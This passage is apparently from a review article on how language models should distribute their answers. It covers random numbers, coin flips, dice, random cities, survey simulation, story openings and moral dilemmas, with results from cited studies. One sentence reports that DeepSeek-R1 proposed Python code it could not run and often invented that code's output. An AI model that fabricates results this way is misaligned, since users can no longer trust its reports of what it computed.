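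The proposal is still a plan for experiments. The nearest evidence is that Springer and colleagues' pretraining labels preserved the variety of stories. But they measured variety by entropy, which can stay high even if the model draws the wrong labels or writes stories that don't fit them.

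## Which spread suits which request

The arguments for variety and for a single answer mostly have different requests in mind. A model's outputs could aim at any of four targets, which give different results even on the kettle sentence:

- **Human frequencies** means giving each answer as often as people do, so "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%.
- **Even coverage** means giving every valid answer the same probability. If "tea" and "coffee" are the only valid words, each gets 50%.
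- **A distribution fixed by the request** means following stated odds. If the user asks for "tea" nine times in ten, the split is 90/10, whatever people drink.
- **One best answer** means writing "tea" every time, if "tea" is the better word.

Here is what each target implies for some other requests:

| Request | Human frequencies | Even coverage | Fixed by the request | One best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
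| A random integer from 0 to 100 | People's favourites | 1/101 each | 1/101 each, on the usual reading | None is best |
| A roll of a fair die | People's favourites | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | None is best |
| A random city | Probably famous cities | Every city equally | Unclear | None is best |
| Whether a popular misconception is true | Often wrong | Always correct | Not stated | Always correct |
| The answer of a simulated survey respondent | The population's shares | Equal shares | The population's shares | The most common answer |
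| The opening of a story | Familiar openings often | Every opening rarely | Not stated | The same polished opening |
| A verdict on a contested moral question | In proportion to support | Each defensible verdict equally | Not stated | One considered reply |

### Random numbers

People have strong favourites among numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* summarises results from the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across their study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7. A model that copied them would say 7 almost three times as often as one that chose evenly, so no model can both match people and choose evenly. When people try to produce random numbers, they also give more small ones than large ones, a bias that *Unravelling the small number bias* (Mingolo, Prpic and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain.

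*Mysteries of mode collapse* compared models on the range from 0 to 100, where an even spread gives each integer about 1%. The base model davinci was fairly close to even, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Changing the prompt often changed its most likely answer, which was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

A model that favours 97 could in principle be faithfully copying somebody who likes 97, since the prompt didn't specify how the speaker chose the number. janus therefore tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the result of a fair die, which removes the reason to copy human favourites. Even then, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. Its spread was fairly even when the prompt looked like a session with a Python interpreter, but much less so when the same code appeared inside a chat.

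Newer open models show the same contrast. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the tuned model was further from an even spread. Tuning doesn't simply move models towards human habits. Between 1 and 10, the favourite was 7, which is also people's favourite digit, in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. But between 1 and 100, the most common favourite was 42, and tuned models almost never chose a multiple of 10. Base models chose round numbers about as often as expected by chance, and Kubovy and Psotka's explanation of human choices doesn't include avoiding them.

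### Dice and coins

A request for a die roll leaves less room for argument because it fixes the probabilities. For a fair die, matching those probabilities means covering the six faces evenly. If the user describes a loaded die that lands on six half the time, even coverage would produce too few sixes.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) tested the simplest case by asking models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 separate requests. At 49%, models answered "0" nearly every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1". All eight models behaved this way, and raising Gemini's temperature to 2 made almost no difference.

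A model would do this if it treated the request as a question with one best answer. Always saying "0" is the best way to predict a coin that shows "1" 49% of the time, but the user asked for a flip, not a prediction. Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer causes or strengthens this behavior.

Asking for several flips in one reply brings the average closer to the stated probability but makes the results too regular. With a stated probability of 15% and ten flips per reply, most models usually gave exactly one "1". Real draws would give exactly one only 35% of the time, and three or more 18% of the time. A user who needs independent flips therefore can't get them by asking for a list.

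Models do no better on more complicated distributions. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for numbers from 15 standard distributions. With 1,000 separate requests for each distribution, 10 of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed the test on about one distribution.

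When the odds are explicit, an easy remedy is to ask for code. Yang and Zhang found that assistants such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write correct code for a biased coin when asked.

### A random city

"Name a random city in the world" doesn't set the odds as clearly. Even coverage requires a list of cities, and the user may not want a town of 20,000 people to come up as often as Tokyo. People would probably name famous cities, or ones they have lived in. Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave the request to GPT-5.5 at its default settings, and the great majority of answers were Valparaíso, Chile. That is far from even, and Valparaíso seems an unlikely favourite for people. Each user sees a plausible random city, so the fault shows only when somebody compares many replies.

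The same thing happens with many other topics. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,442 requests of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly" and sampled 30 answers to each. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer at least 20 times on 77.7% of the requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 54.5%.

They then put each request into 30 everyday situations. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences persisted. The open model Olmo-3-7B-SFT chose 42 as its random number 73% of the time, but only 13% of the time in situations such as picking a raffle number. When asked for a butterfly, it still chose the monarch in 93% of cases. But one of those situations was choosing a well-known butterfly for a birthday invitation, where the monarch may be a good choice. Rewording a request can change which target is right, so a preference that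 persists isn't always a fault.

### Misconceptions, survey answers and story openings

If 60% of people believe a falsehood, a model that matches human frequencies will repeat it in 60% of its replies. Covering the valid answers evenly and always giving the best answer both produce the same reply here, because only one answer is valid. This requires "best" to mean correct rather than most probable. But if the user asks what a typical person would say, the falsehood is the right reply.

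A model simulating a survey respondent should match the human frequencies in the population the request specifies. If residents split 50/30/20 over car-free streets, a model that always gives the most common answer has a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.50 from the residents' answers. A model that gives each answer a third of the time has a TVD of 0.17, but it raises the smallest group's share from 20% to 33%. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that when people's values differ, outputs that are all alike inevitably favour one part of the population.

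None of the four targets fits story openings very well. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite a dataset written by GPT-4 in which 59% of the stories begin "Once upon a time". Matching human frequencies would probably keep this opening fairly common in children's stories, while even coverage would make it no more likely than any other acceptable opening, including dull ones. A reader who asks for a second story mostly wants a good one that differs from the first, but none of the targets depends on what the reader has already seen.

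### A contested moral question

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making models less certain brings their moral choices closer to people's. It used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. A large earlier survey had measured how nine features, such as age, sex, social status and the number of lives at stake, affect whom people spare. Kwon and colleagues estimated the same nine effects for 32 open models and calculated their distance from the human figures.

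To add uncertainty, they randomly switched off 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. Developers normally use this technique, called dropout, only during training. At 10%, 24 models moved closer to people, seven further away, and one stayed the same. The distance for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.703 to 0.550.

However, the models didn't become less certain about each dilemma. Suppose a model chooses the first option with 90% probability in every dilemma. The entropy of its choices pooled over all dilemmas is 0.47 bits. If it instead favours the first option in half the dilemmas and the second in the other half, still with 90% probability, the pooled entropy rises to 1 bit. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that pooled entropy rose while the average entropy within a dilemma hardly changed. The improvement may therefore come from choices that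 depend more on who is in the road, so it isn't good evidence that a wider spread of verdicts on one dilemma matches people better.

The score also compares average preferences, not how often people give each verdict. Agreement got worse on some features, including age and species. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether a model should copy people here, since people's judgements are flawed and random choices are risky when lives are at stake. A model that matched the survey perfectly would also copy any preference in it for sparing people of a particular sex or social status.

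As with the car-free streets, the right spread for the same dilemma depends on the purpose of the request. Someone who wants advice is better served by one reply that sets out the main positions, while a researcher who wants to predict the survey needs the human frequencies.

### Variety only where it helps

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that the right kind of variety depends on the task. They sort requests into eight categories, including questions with one correct answer, random choices, mathematics problems, creative writing and advice, and define what counts as a meaningful difference in each. Two solutions to a mathematics problem should reach the same answer but may use different methods, while two stories should differ in something like plot or setting, not only in wording.

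Common ways of increasing variety don't reflect this distinction. Jain and colleagues drew five responses to each of 344 prompts. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diverse responses produced about two different answers on average, so some were wrong. On mathematics problems, where using different methods would have been harmless, general requests for diversity didn't produce them.

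One alternative is to have the model classify the prompt and then follow an instruction for that category, such as to vary the genre and point of view of a story. With this method, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave one answer to factual questions. Models found two or three methods for mathematics problems, and their responses to open-ended requests varied more than with general instructions. For random choices, the category instructions made no significant difference.

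The measure suits stories better than dice. It counts how many of the five responses differ, and for everything except questions with one correct answer, Jain and colleagues treat five as the maximum to aim for. But five rolls of a fair die all differ only 9% of the time:

(6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / 6⁵ = 0.09

A model that always listed five different numbers would get a perfect score without behaving like a fair die. So the results show that a model can vary its answers selectively, but not that it can give each answer at the right rate.

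### Inferring the target from the prompt

All this depends on the model recognizing which target the user wants. In Jain and colleagues' tests, commercial models put about 85% of prompts in the right category, and open models only about 50%. Confusing advice with creative writing does little harm, since both call for variety. But if a model treats a factual question as a creative one, the user may get a false answer, while treating a creative request as a factual one produces a predictable story. This difference is a reason to stay with one answer when the category is unclear.

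Better classification can't solve the problem completely, because the prompt may not contain the necessary information. "Pick a number between 1 and 10" could decide a raffle, which needs an even spread, or test what a friend is likely to say, for which 7 is the best guess. The prompt also doesn't show how many times somebody will send it. A person who asks once for a customer's order and a company that asks 1,000 times may use the same words, but only the company will notice if every customer orders tea.

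A model may work out the right distribution and still fail to sample from it. Yang and Zhang described a genetics task in which the best policy was to assign a fragment to gene A 40% of the time and to gene B otherwise. All five models worked out this policy in their reasoning, then almost always chose B. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before choosing a random number. In more than 60% of the samples, the model proposed a Python function, which it could not run, and in many of these it invented the output. Access to a real random number generator would fix this failure, but the model would still have to recognise when to use it.

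### One adaptable model or two models side by side

A developer could train one model to adjust its spread to each request. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues used their categories in the reward for reinforcement learning. This increased variety where they wanted it and suppressed it elsewhere. Users of such a model don't need to know about distributions, but they have to rely on the model to interpret the prompt correctly.

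The other option is to offer a base model alongside the assistant, as Christiano suggested. The developer then learns something from the choice of model that the prompt leaves out. The base model is clearly better for some purposes. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the base version of OLMo-2-7B had a TVD of 0.063 from an even spread when asked for an integer from 1 to 30, compared with 0.520 for the tuned version.

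But base models don't suit every request for variety. The base version of gemma-3-1b put only 34% of its probability on a valid number, even with two worked examples in the prompt. A base model also has a single distribution learned from text, so choosing one doesn't specify whether the output should match human frequencies or cover the options evenly. A line of code can simulate a fair die exactly, while a base model can at best approximate it.

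Separate models seem most useful to people who send the same prompt many times, such as survey researchers. These users know which spread they need, and they can filter out invalid responses and check the results against real answers. Somebody who asks an assistant for one story or one city has little reason to switch models, because they can't tell from a single reply that other users get the same one. Variety for these users has to come from the assistant itself, or from a system that automatically passes the request to a base model or a random number generator.
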